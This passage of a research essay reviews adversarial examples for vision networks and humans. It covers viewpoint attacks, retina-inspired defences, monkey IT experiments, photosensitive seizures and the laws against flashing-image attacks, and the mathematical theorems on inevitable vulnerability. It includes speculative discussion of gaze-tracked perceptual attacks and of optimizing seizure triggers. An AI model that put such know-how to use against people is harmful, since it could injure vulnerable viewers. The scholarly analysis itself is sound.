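A network that misclassifies an object from one viewpoint may get it right after a small movement of the camera. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes *ViewFool*, an attack that therefore searches for a spread of viewpoints that fool the network, around an object reconstructed from photographs. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a similar search as a defence in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. They repeatedly find varied viewpoints that fool a network and train the network on them, which made several classifiers markedly more robust to changes of view.

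A person who doesn't recognise an object from an odd angle can move to a better one, because people recognise most objects from most angles. Moving wouldn't reliably help a network that failed in 97% of poses, since ten poses chosen at random would all mislead it about 74% of the time. Adversarial viewpoints are also a different kind of failure from the one in the crocodile conjecture, which concerns a tiny change to a clear picture rather than a picture that is unusual from the start.

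### Do networks with a fovea resist attack?

If uneven sampling explained human robustness, adding it to a network should help even when the attacker knows about it. Reddy and colleagues tested two networks with uneven sampling. The first resampled each picture densely around a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. The second took crops of four sizes around the point and shrank the larger three to the size of the smallest, much as the visual cortex analyses a scene at several scales. Both networks averaged their scores over five fixation points, the centre and the four corners.

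The attacker knew these points and could compute gradients through the sampling, so the attack was adapted to the defence. Both designs still improved accuracy, by up to about 30 percentage points, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.02 or less. At larger budgets they made little difference, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to about zero at 0.05. Adversarial training did better throughout. Sampling the picture more coarsely but evenly made networks less robust, so the benefit came from uneven sampling. Reddy and colleagues suspect that it leads networks to learn larger features.

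Shah and Raj kept the pixel grid but imitated the retina in other ways. Their method, R-Blur, adds noise to a picture, then blurs it and removes its colour, with both effects growing stronger farther from the fixation point. A second network predicts five places where a person would look, and the classifier averages its scores over them. Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with other designs under a strong white-box attack and took steps to avoid being misled by masked gradients.

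| Network tested by Shah and Raj on large photographs | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| Retina-like resampling, as in Reddy and colleagues | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| First layers modelled on early visual cortex | 68.7% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% |

R-Blur has a real advantage over the ordinary network, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. These attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of at most 0.008, which is within the limit of the crocodile conjecture. Only part of the gain comes from imitating gaze. Shah and Raj removed parts of the method one at a time and found that noise during training mattered most, followed by the uneven blur. Using several fixations instead of one also helped significantly, but blurring the whole picture evenly helped very little.

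Some evidence for R-Blur doesn't depend on any particular attack failing. Shah and Raj added random noise to each picture 100,000 times and calculated, with at least 99.9% confidence, a radius within which no perturbation can change the most common answer. A version of R-Blur trained without noise still achieved more than half the certified accuracy of the full one. Uneven blur and colour loss therefore provide some protection by themselves, though only against small changes, with an ℓ2 norm of about 1 or less.

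Another retina-inspired result is less convincing. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitates the electrical links that smooth signals between neighbouring cells in the retina. A ResNet-50 with this filter, trained on noisy pictures, kept 75.7% accuracy under a one-step attack and 83.1% under projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps. Repeated steps should do at least as much damage as a single one, so the higher accuracy is a warning sign of masked gradients. Yue and colleagues also report that the filter's advantage disappears if gradients can pass through it during training. They relate this to the lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina, but the same thing would happen if the filter mainly hid the gradient.

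Pramod and Deza still list it as an open hypothesis that foveation makes vision robust. They argue that foveation does more than save computation, and cite experiments in which images imitating the jumbled detail of peripheral vision were hard to recognise in much the same way as images generated from adversarially trained networks. That may point to a shared mechanism. In another study they cite, however, networks trained on such images got better at detecting objects but not at classifying them.

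### Agents that move to get a better look

A moving viewer can choose views that reduce its uncertainty, rather than only averaging the views it happens to get. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained simulated agents to do this. One part of the system combines each new view with what the agent has already seen, and another selects the next camera position. The training rewards movements that reduce uncertainty and lead to the right answer.

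Yang and colleagues tested the agents against adversarial patches, which can completely change a small area. In the face-recognition test, a patch in the form of patterned glasses made a network mistake one person for another. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which describes the earlier system they built on, assumes an attacker who optimizes the patch's average effect over camera positions. This is another form of expectation over transformation.

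Without a defence, the patches succeeded at least 98% of the time. Moving the camera at random cut the success rates of three attacks to between 4% and 8%, but an attack designed to work from many 3D viewpoints still succeeded 77% of the time. When the defence combined the views more intelligently but did not choose them, the success rate of an attack adapted to it fell to 31%. With learned camera movements and further training, that rate fell to 4%.

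The 4% figure is probably too low. Yang and colleagues developed their adapted attack from a viewpoint attack that succeeded 7% of the time against the same finished system. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the adapted attack evidently wasn't the best available. In a separate test with scanned 3D objects, an adapted attack succeeded 29% of the time against the moving agent and between 45% and 100% against the single-view defences.

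Choosing views therefore seems to protect against attacks that random movement doesn't stop. The results don't show how well it would work against faint changes spread over a whole scene. A patch leaves the rest of the object untouched, so an agent can find views with plenty of reliable evidence, but a change that covers the whole scene would appear in every view.

### Eight glimpses of a scene

Gaziv and colleagues came closest to testing an attack on a real brain during eye movements. They photographed 12 everyday scenes with a smartphone and cut eight crops from each to imitate a person looking at different parts of the scene. A monkey saw each crop for about 180 milliseconds, with a 20-millisecond gap between crops to represent the eyes' jump. The whole sequence took 1.6 seconds.

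The researchers tried to produce a pattern of activity that spelled "MIT" when drawn as a grid. Producing it all at once would have needed 91 recording sites, so they divided it into 11 columns and produced each one separately with the same six sites in IT cortex. For each column, they designed perturbations for eight crops of each of 12 scenes. The letters were recognisable when they averaged the changes in activity over the 96 crops. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ when ordinary photographs appeared in random order.

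Rapidly changing input therefore doesn't stop an attacker from steering IT neurons. But each crop had its own perturbation, and the crops always appeared in the same order, so the attacker knew where and when each simulated fixation would land. The monkey's real eyes stayed near the central dot. An attacker targeting someone who looks around freely would have to predict or track each fixation and change the picture in time. The experiment doesn't show whether one fixed alteration of a scene could produce the same pattern at every glimpse.

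The monkey experiment does offer some evidence about smaller eye movements. The monkeys could let their gaze wander at least 2.5 degrees from the dot, about 70 pixels on these pictures, before a trial ended. How far it actually wandered is unclear, but if a perturbation worked only when every pixel fell on a particular cone, its effect would very likely have disappeared when averaged over 25 showings.

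### What gaze tracking and control of the screen would remove

Experiments on people suggest that eye movements are not their main protection. Elsayed and colleagues showed people images too briefly for them to look at a second point, yet changes made to fool ordinary networks raised their error rate only modestly. The wormhole images, which were designed with a robust network, still misled people who had time for several fixations. Their changes form shapes large enough to survive a shift of gaze.

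Eye movements could still help protect against an attack nobody has tried, in which fine patterns target one person's visual system. To judge how much vulnerability eye movements might be hiding, we need to separate the features of vision that an attacker could work around with better equipment from those that would still be obstacles.

| Feature of vision | What an attacker with precise gaze tracking and full control of the display could do |
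|---|---|
| Jumps between fixations | Show a new perturbation after each jump |
| Small drifts | Move the picture with the eye |
| Two eyes | Send each eye its own picture through a headset |
| Head movements | Redraw the scene for each new position |
| Blurred periphery | Put fine changes at the centre of gaze, but not make the periphery resolve them |
| Combining glimpses over time | Try to make successive glimpses agree on the same wrong object |

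The first four features protect people mainly by making the input unpredictable, like a network defence that transforms its input at random. This protection would shrink as tracking improved. Computing perturbations quickly enough is a practical obstacle, since Gaziv and colleagues typically used 5,000 gradient steps for each one. But an attacker who controls the screen knows the picture in advance, so they could prepare perturbations for many possible gaze positions and switch between them as the eyes move.

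Gaze data may not be hard to get. Some headsets save computing power by drawing fine detail only where the wearer is looking. This affects the graphics processor's performance, and *EyeSpy* (2026) describes how software can use that effect to infer where the wearer is looking. It also describes ways to detect such spying, although an attacker could vary the method to avoid detection.

The last two features are part of how vision works, so better tracking would not remove them. For example, if the brain weighs each glimpse against earlier ones, one misleading glimpse may not be enough to fool it. The network experiments suggest that uneven sampling alone provides only modest protection, while the moving agents gained more from combining and choosing their views. Neither result measures how much these features protect people.

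With a real object, the attacker can't swap the pattern between glimpses. One set of surface colours has to mislead the viewer from every angle, in changing light and through both eyes, so the attacker can't avoid the added visibility that Athalye and colleagues found such patterns need. Their turtle shows that a network can be fooled under those conditions, but they didn't test it on people.

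## Can crafted images disrupt brain function outright?

In some people, a large flickering light causes a photosensitive seizure, a burst of abnormal brain activity that can produce jerking, a blank stare or loss of consciousness. Certain striped patterns and colour changes can do the same. Moving the eyes gives little protection against a large flickering light, because the flicker reaches the brain wherever the person looks. Closing the eyes may not help either, because the eyelids let bright light through and spread it across the retina.

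A seizure triggered by an image is a different kind of failure from misidentifying an object. Someone who mistakes bananas for a crocodile still has a working visual system, whereas someone having a seizure may be unable to respond at all. Computer security has a similar distinction between making a program return a false result and crashing it.

### Who is susceptible?

About 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, according to English studies cited in *Visually sensitive seizures*, a review by Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) for the US Epilepsy Foundation. It is most common in adolescents, affects about twice as many females as males, and runs in families. *Frequently asked questions and answers on Visually-Provoked (Photosensitive) epilepsy* (Kasteleijn-Nolst Trenité, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that visually provoked seizures affect 2% of people with epilepsy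 and 10% of adolescents with epilepsy. Most studies find that more than half of those affected in childhood outgrow the seizures.

For every person with photosensitive epilepsy, very roughly 12 to 320 people show an abnormal response to flashing light on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Studies of people without epilepsy have found this photoparoxysmal response in 0.3% to 8% of them, with the highest figures in children. Doctors treat the response as a sign of risk and not as a seizure, but the distinction is not always clear. In one experiment that Fisher and colleagues describe, people were slower at a movement task during the response, and the experimenters argued that these responses were really brief seizures.

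### How flicker and stripes drive the visual cortex

Nobody fully understands how a visual pattern starts a seizure. Fisher and colleagues conclude that an abnormal EEG response requires both a large response in the visual cortex and synchrony, meaning that many neurons are active in step. Stripes that drift steadily in one direction cause discomfort and a large response but don't provoke seizures, presumably because they don't synchronize the neurons. The synchronized activity also has to cover a large enough area of cortex, and that area differs from person to person. This helps explain why a large screen is riskier than a small one. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (2026) reports that the risk from stripes rises in proportion to the area of visual cortex they stimulate.

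Gamma oscillations, in which many neurons' activity rises and falls together 30 to 80 times a second, may link these patterns to seizures. In 2017, Dora Hermes and two colleagues compared published recordings from healthy visual cortex with published findings on photosensitive patients. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Some Images Trigger Seizures*, the kinds of image that produced stronger gamma oscillations in healthy people were also more likely to provoke seizures, or the activity that precedes them, in patients. The overall amount of neural activity was a much weaker predictor. High-contrast bars produce strong gamma oscillations, but clouds and many natural scenes don't. Because the comparison drew on separate studies of different people, it shows a correlation but doesn't establish that gamma oscillations cause seizures.

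In *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations*, Hermes, Petridou and colleagues (2019) recorded from electrodes on the visual cortex of three patients who looked at 86 still images. Striped patterns raised gamma power by up to 2,000%. Curved patterns, which contain edges at many angles, produced little gamma, even though other measures showed that the cortex responded strongly to them.

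Colour also matters, and red is the most troublesome. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* cites work in which red-blue or red-green flicker often provoked abnormal EEG responses in patients, while blue-green flicker provoked far fewer. Fisher and colleagues describe evidence for two routes, one that depends on deep red light and another that depends on brightness, whatever the colour. Lenses designed for only one route failed in about half of the cases tested, but lenses designed for both suppressed the response in 90%.

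### The Pokémon broadcast

The largest known incident took place in Japan on 16 December 1997, when about 4.6 million households watched an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon. In one scene, an explosion filled the screen with rapidly alternating red and blue for about four seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers, most of them children and teenagers, to hospitals, which admitted 208. Many of the others recovered on the way, and not all 685 had had a seizure.

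About 12,000 children who hadn't gone to hospital reported milder symptoms, which looked more like mass hysteria than seizures. A health ministry report found that 10.4% of viewers had some symptom, such as a headache or dizziness. There was only one ambulance case for about every 6,700 households watching. That is broadly in line with the rarity of photosensitive epilepsy, so the hospital figures don't suggest that the scene overwhelmed ordinary brains. The milder reports are hard to interpret because bright flicker and worry about a frightening news story can both cause headaches in healthy people.

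Most of the people affected had no reason to expect a seizure. In a three-year follow-up of 103 patients, only 24% had a seizure before the broadcast, and 22% had one afterwards. A 1998 study of the incident, summarized in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, a review of published cases, concluded that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity that even dim, deep red flicker can reveal.

### Deliberate attacks and the law

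The cartoon's makers meant no harm, but others have since used flashing images as weapons. In December 2016, someone used Twitter to send a flashing image with a threatening message to Kurt Eichenwald, a *Newsweek* journalist known to have epilepsy. Eichenwald had a seizure. Police arrested a man in Maryland the following March, and a Texas grand jury indicted him for aggravated assault, treating the image as a deadly weapon. In 2018, a federal judge let Eichenwald's civil claim for battery proceed, although the only contact was light from a screen.

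In 2019, attackers aimed flashing posts at followers of the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter account. The foundation filed criminal complaints. The Epilepsy Society, a British charity, suffered similar attacks.

Section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023 then made it a specific offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to send a flashing image electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone had a seizure. Goodfellow's wide definition of an adversarial example likewise covers failed attempts.

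### Limits and automatic screening

Broadcasters and web designers can prevent many of these seizures by limiting the rate, brightness and size of flashes. Brightness limits are in candelas per square metre (cd/m²), a measure of the light coming from each part of a screen.

| Guidance | When flashing becomes a concern |
|---|---|
| Epilepsy Foundation panel (2005) | 3 to 60 flashes a second, brighter than 20 cd/m², over at least 10% of the visual field, for half a second or more |
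| UK television | More than 3 flashes a second, with limits on brightness and on red flashes over more than a quarter of the screen |
| Japanese television | More than 3 flashes a second if they include red, or more than 5 if they don't |
| Web accessibility guidelines | More than 3 flashes a second, unless they are small or faint |

Some guidelines also cover stripes. *Characterizing the patterned images that precipitate seizures* (2005) proposed limits for bright stripes that last more than half a second and fill over a quarter of the screen, and estimated that these limits would protect at least two-thirds of susceptible patients. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024) compared five major sets of rules, which still differ, in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*. In the latest expert consensus, *Visually-provoked seizures*, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) extend the advice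 to designers of video games, virtual reality and public buildings.

Software can check video against such limits before anyone watches it. The Harding analyser looks for flashes and patterns. The Japanese broadcaster NHK built a tool that warns its production staff. Other programs check streamed video in near real time. TikTok warns people who upload a risky video and lets viewers skip it.

Editing can remove much of the danger while leaving the content recognisable. Researchers weakened the red-blue flicker in the *Pokémon* scenes and showed them to patients. Neuroscience for Kids' *New TV Filter Battles Pokemon Seizures* reports that the edited scenes caused seizures in 8.7% of trials on an ordinary television and 4.3% on one with a faster refresh rate. Fisher and colleagues describe the outcome as abnormal EEG responses, which is more plausible for a laboratory experiment.

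The rules appear to have helped. A Japanese study found that fewer people had a first seizure while watching television after the guidelines came in. But televisions were also improving, which may explain part of any decline. The UK regulator ITC's *Guidance Note for Licensees on Flashing Images and Regular Patterns in Television* (2001) explains that older European sets added their own flicker. In one experiment with photosensitive people, 59% had abnormal EEG activity in front of a set that refreshed 50 times a second, but only 29% did at 100 times a second.

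Incidents still happen. A television advertisement for the London Olympics, which showed rippling water, reportedly triggered seizures in 30 susceptible viewers. Disney-Pixar re-edited *Incredibles 2* after reports of seizures in cinemas. Broadcasters' checks don't cover other sources of flicker. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (2025) describes a nine-year-old girl who had a seizure while looking at a toy-like pen with a flashing red light. In the clinic, the same pen produced an abnormal EEG response within three seconds.

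### How close is the parallel with adversarial examples?

Flashes that trigger photosensitive seizures don't meet the strict definition of an adversarial example. They don't depend on any particular picture or make the viewer see any particular wrong object. They are also obvious to everyone watching, including the great majority they don't harm.

The size of the change in each frame is a poor guide to this difference. One program for streamed video gives a warning when brightness repeatedly changes by at least 10% of its maximum over about a quarter of the screen. If the rest of the screen stays the same, the root-mean-square change is

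√(0.25 × 0.10²) = 0.05

or 5% of the brightness range. The wormhole images allowed 7.7% of the pixel range. The two scales aren't identical, because a screen's brightness doesn't rise in proportion to the stored pixel values, and the warning level is deliberately cautious. Even so, a flash can be no larger than a wormhole perturbation by this measure and still be far more noticeable, because it covers a large area evenly and keeps repeating. A norm computed on a single image doesn't measure either property.

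The neural effects differ too. The attacks on monkeys mainly disturbed a few chosen neurons, whereas a photosensitive seizure begins when large numbers of neurons in the visual cortex fire together, and it can then spread through much of the brain.

Photosensitive seizures also affect few people, whereas almost any network with ordinary training has adversarial examples. The people affected tend to have an unusually excitable visual cortex, so the seizures look more like a fault in some brains than a general feature of human vision. But the stripes that can trigger seizures also produce strong gamma oscillations in healthy people and can make them uncomfortable, so susceptible people may be at one end of a range.

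Such a rare weakness would be easy to miss in the experiments on adversarial images. If 1 person in 4,000 has it, a study with 119 participants, like the one that produced the wormhole images, has only about a 3% chance of including anyone affected. Even if one such person took part, averaging everyone's answers would hide the effect. People discovered photosensitivity because millions encounter flickering light and some collapse. A rare tendency to briefly see the wrong object would be much less likely to attract a doctor's attention.

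Photosensitive seizures therefore show that the brain cannot safely handle every image, but they are weak evidence about subtle attacks on perception. People discovered these seizures without using gradients. Doctors were describing seizures from bright light by 1881, and a 1953 report described a boy who had them when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie.

### Could optimization find stronger images?

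The known seizure triggers, such as strobe lights and stripes, are simple, and people came across them by accident or chose them by hand. An optimized image might be more dangerous to people who are already susceptible, or might affect people who aren't. Fisher and colleagues' 2022 review discusses hundreds of studies but describes no attempt to optimize a trigger. This is only weak evidence that stronger triggers don't exist, because experimenters can't ethically provoke thousands of seizures to improve an image, and anyone who found a more dangerous one would have good reason not to publish it.

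Routine EEG tests are the nearest thing to a systematic search. Technicians show patients bright flashes at a range of speeds and watch for an abnormal response, which gives them a graded signal well before a major seizure. In a nationwide British study, 0.7% of patients had some kind of seizure during the test and 0.04% had a major convulsion. These rates are low partly because technicians are trained to stop when they see a seizure building. The tests show that most people tolerate strong flicker at many speeds, but they cover only a few kinds of stimulus. Fisher and colleagues point out that everyday life contains a far larger range of possible triggers.

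A computer model offers some indirect evidence about still images. Hermes and colleagues designed theirs to predict gamma oscillations from any greyscale picture. It measures the contrast at eight orientations within the patch of the image that a group of neurons responds to. It then computes

response = g × (variance across the eight orientations)ⁿ

where g and n are constants fitted to the recordings. The variance is high when one orientation dominates, as in a set of parallel stripes, and low when the patch contains edges at many angles. The model explained 75% of the variation in gamma responses to pictures it had not been fitted to. It gave most natural photographs low scores, with occasional exceptions where something in the scene resembled stripes.

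If the model is right, optimizing a still image to drive strong gamma oscillations would push it towards the plain, high-contrast stripes that safety guidelines already cover. But the model ignores colour and flicker, the recordings came from only three people, and another group that used photographs of objects and scenes reached opposite conclusions about what drives gamma. The monkey experiments also showed that a model can predict responses to familiar images well and still be wrong about images designed to exploit it. Even strong gamma oscillations are only a risk factor, since healthy people produce them without having seizures.

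Researchers could learn more without provoking any seizures. In trials of epilepsy drugs, doctors already measure patients' EEG response to flicker every hour for up to three days and use it as the outcome. Similar measurements could show whether a model correctly predicts which edits make a risky video safer. Hermes and her colleagues planned to use such predictions to protect people by identifying street scenes, stations and interiors likely to cause seizures.

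## Do proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable apply to brains?

Experimenters can show people only a tiny share of all possible images, but a mathematical proof can cover the rest. In 2018, several groups proved that, under certain assumptions, every classifier has adversarial examples. In these proofs, a classifier is any rule that gives each image one label. A person fits that definition if we take the label to be the answer they would give most often. The proofs use no facts about neurons, training or gradients. If their assumptions held for natural images, people would have adversarial examples too, even if every attempt to find one had failed.

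### Why almost every point is near a border

The proofs rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any region that fills at least half the space lies close to almost every point in it.

On a globe with a radius of 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator covers about 10% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture, less than a ten-millionth of the surface lies outside that band. A point's distance from the equator depends on just one of its coordinates. The squares of all 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in size.

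The same is true of an equator at any tilt, so if a classifier split the sphere in half along one, almost every point would be within 0.1 of the border. Any other border that split the sphere in half would have at least as many points close to it. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry.

Shafahi and colleagues built their theorem on this inequality. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), they begin with images that lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose a classifier gives the label "banana" to at most half of the sphere. The proof then has four steps:

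1. The points with any other label cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within a distance ε of that region cover at least 1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. A banana picture is safe only if it has the label "banana" and lies more than ε from every point with another label. Safe points therefore cover at most √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
4. Let V be the peak density of real banana pictures, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. The share of banana pictures that are safe is at most V times the area in step 3.

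For a randomly chosen banana picture, the chance that the classifier already mislabels it, or that a change of at most ε would move it to another label, is therefore at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

### From the sphere to real pixel values

Digital images lie in an n-dimensional cube rather than on a sphere, because each of their n values can be anything from 0 to 1. To handle the cube, Shafahi and colleagues start with n independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, for which a similar inequality holds. If a region has at least half the probability, the points within a distance t of it have a probability of at least Φ(t), the chance that a single number from the bell curve falls below t.

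Applying Φ to each number turns it into a pixel value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so two points at distance t before the conversion are no more than t/√(2π) apart in the cube. Points within √(2π) × ε of each other before the conversion are therefore within the budget of ε in the cube, and the safe points fill at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) × ε) of the cube.

The standard bound on the tail of a bell curve is

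1 − Φ(z) < exp(−z²/2) / (z × √(2π))

Putting z = √(2π) × ε makes the exponent −πε² and the denominator 2πε. If U is the peak density of a class compared with an even spread over the cube, the chance that a picture is mislabelled or vulnerable is at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead, which makes it look stronger than it is. The error comes from a version of the tail bound in the appendix that omits the division by 2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also correct this error.

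For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and the bound guarantees that at least 98.6% of pictures are mislabelled or vulnerable at an ℓ2 budget of 1. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget is a root-mean-square change of 0.26% of the pixel range, about a quarter of what the crocodile conjecture allows. If natural images were spread out like this, human vision would be very fragile under the prediction-change definition.

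### Why natural images escape the bound

An image drawn uniformly at random from the cube looks like television static. In natural images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and this regularity makes U enormous.

At ε = 1, the bound guarantees something only if U is below about 145. A class spread evenly over a fraction v of the cube has U = 1/v, so the bound guarantees nothing for such a class if it fills less than about 0.7% of the cube. This condition is very easy to meet. The pictures with 3,072 values in which no value is above 0.5 include every possible dim picture, most of them static, yet they fill only 2^−3072 of the cube, a fraction with 924 zeros after the decimal point. For a class spread evenly over those pictures, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is enough to change every value by 47% of its range.

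The bound is weaker still for the kind of budget in the crocodile conjecture. On the cube, the formula is the same for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, it multiplies U by about 16, so the bound is negative even for static, which has the lowest possible U of 1. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that helps when the classifier assigns a class only a small part of the cube, but it still requires the class to be spread out.

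They also showed that adding pixels doesn't by itself make images easier to attack. If we replace each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b by b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 norm needed to fool every possible classifier grows exactly b-fold, so the change per pixel stays the same. They attribute the differences between data sets to complexity. Even after adversarial training, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks trained on enlarged digits with almost the same number of values per image.

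### Theorems with other assumptions

Some proofs apply only to classifiers that make mistakes even without an attack. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a classifier gets a small fixed share of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, that distance is at most about 0.1, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

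*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended this argument to every space with concentration of measure. The proof expands the region where the classifier is wrong until it covers half of the space. A second small expansion then covers almost all of it. The paper left open whether natural images form such a space.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator that takes d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve and turns them into an image. The generator is smooth, so small changes to the numbers make only small changes to the image. Let L be the most that the image can change per unit of change in the numbers. If no class contains more than half of the images, a change of norm 2L is enough to alter any classifier's answer for more than 80% of images.

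Whether 2L is small depends on d, because Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical norm is about √d. If L is 1, the required change is 2% of an image's norm when d is 10,000, but 20% when d is 100. They conclude that either small changes can fool humans, or no smooth, high-dimensional generator of this kind can describe natural images.

| Theorem | Assumption about the images | Assumption about the classifier | What the small change does |
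|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | The class is spread widely over a sphere or cube | It gives the class at most half of the space | Moves the picture to a label other than its original one |
| Gilmer and colleagues | They are spread evenly over two spheres | It already makes some errors | Reaches an error |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | They come from any space with concentration of measure | It already makes some errors | Reaches an error |
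| Fawzi and colleagues | They come from a smooth generator with many inputs | No label covers more than half of the images | Changes the answer |

The last column matters for people because of the labelling problem. The theorems of Shafahi and Fawzi show only that a small change would alter the answer, and the new answer might be right. In Fawzi's theorem, the generator could also have produced the altered image, so if the theorem applied to natural images, it would show that real pictures of different things lie close together. The other two theorems guarantee mistakes, but only for a viewer who already makes some, and a viewer whose judgment defines the truth makes none. They could apply to one person measured against the consensus of many.

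Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that usually agree must share adversarial examples. If a person and a network disagreed on 5% of images, some change of norm 2L would alter both answers for at least 73% of images. This is consistent with most network attacks failing on people, because those attacks search for any change that fools the network, not for one that alters both answers.

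*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that when the components of an input vary independently, an attacker can also find the damaging changes, in time that grows only moderately with the number of components. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are far from independent, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could find such changes for people.

Other theorems make assumptions about the classifier instead of the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that certain networks with random, untrained connections almost always have adversarial examples. Random connections are a poor model of a visual system shaped by evolution and experience, so this result has little bearing on people.

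### What a robust classifier needs

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines what images must be like for a robust classifier to exist. It identifies the key property as data concentration, which means that nearly all natural inputs of a class lie in a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Despite the similar name, data concentration has the opposite effect to concentration of measure. In an evenly filled space, concentration of measure puts almost every point near a border, but a tightly packed class can stay well away from one.

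Their proof scales the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose changes of norm ε can fool a classifier on only a share δ of images. Then, for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its images must lie more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits this inner part to (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume, where n is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and an ε of 0.01, that is about one part in 25 trillion, because almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its boundary.

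Packing each class into a small region isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition that keeps the classes apart. Suppose each class has a region that holds all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's region. Then some classifier makes errors on at most δ + γ of images under attack. It assigns to each class every point within ε of that class's region, except points that are also within ε of another class's region.

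They also constructed a case in which the sphere theorem doesn't rule out a robust classifier. One class is concentrated around a single point of the sphere, and the other is spread evenly over everything more than 0.1 from that point. The first class's peak density is infinite, so the theorem's bound guarantees nothing, and a classifier that divides the sphere with a plane is robust.

None of this shows that people are robust. Pal and colleagues assume that people are robust, both to argue that the inevitability theorems must be missing something and to suggest that natural images are concentrated, so it would be circular to use that concentration as proof of human robustness. Their second premise, that some networks are provably robust to a modest degree on ordinary image collections, doesn't involve people. But even if natural classes are both concentrated and well separated, it follows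 only that some robust classifier exists, and the brain may not be one.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) later made the link exact by proving that a classifier is robust on a set of images if and only if those images are concentrated in a way defined by the classifier's own answers. This doesn't avoid the difficulty, because applying the result to a person would require already knowing how that person responds to every small change in the images.

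### Measuring real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how vulnerable classifiers of real pictures must be because of concentration of measure. A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong, and every picture within the attack budget of that region is vulnerable. The researchers looked for the error region that would leave the fewest pictures vulnerable, drawing boxes around dense clusters of pictures and treating everything outside the boxes as errors.

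On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, they found a region that contained 14% of the pictures and left 29% vulnerable. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a similar error rate on clean pictures, made errors on 53% under attack. Concentration of measure therefore can't account for the whole 53%, and it may account for less than 29%, because a better search might have found a region that left fewer pictures vulnerable. The two figures were much closer for handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, where the best region left 8.3% vulnerable and the robust network made errors on 10.7% under attack.

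These limits would apply to people as well as networks, but they become looser as the error rate falls. A search on CIFAR-10 found an error region that covered about 6% of pictures and left only 18% vulnerable. The search doesn't show that any learning process could produce a classifier whose errors fall in that region.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured data concentration more directly. They took photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and a set of AI-generated pictures, and shrank them to several resolutions. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box that held all its pictures, and expressed it as

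λ = −ln(volume) / n

A higher λ means tighter packing. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With a λ of 0.80, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until the root-mean-square change reaches about half the pixel range.

The boxes are probably too small, because the researchers had only hundreds or a few thousand original pictures for each class and made more by flipping, rotating and cropping them. But the error could be large without changing the conclusion. For the theorem to be informative about an attack with a root-mean-square change of 1%, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, which is less than 1/2,000 of the estimate for the seeds.

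Attacks on networks became easier at higher resolutions, at least when measured by the change per value. If the theorem explained adversarial examples, tighter packing should have made the networks safer. The table gives, for the most robust network at each resolution, the change needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

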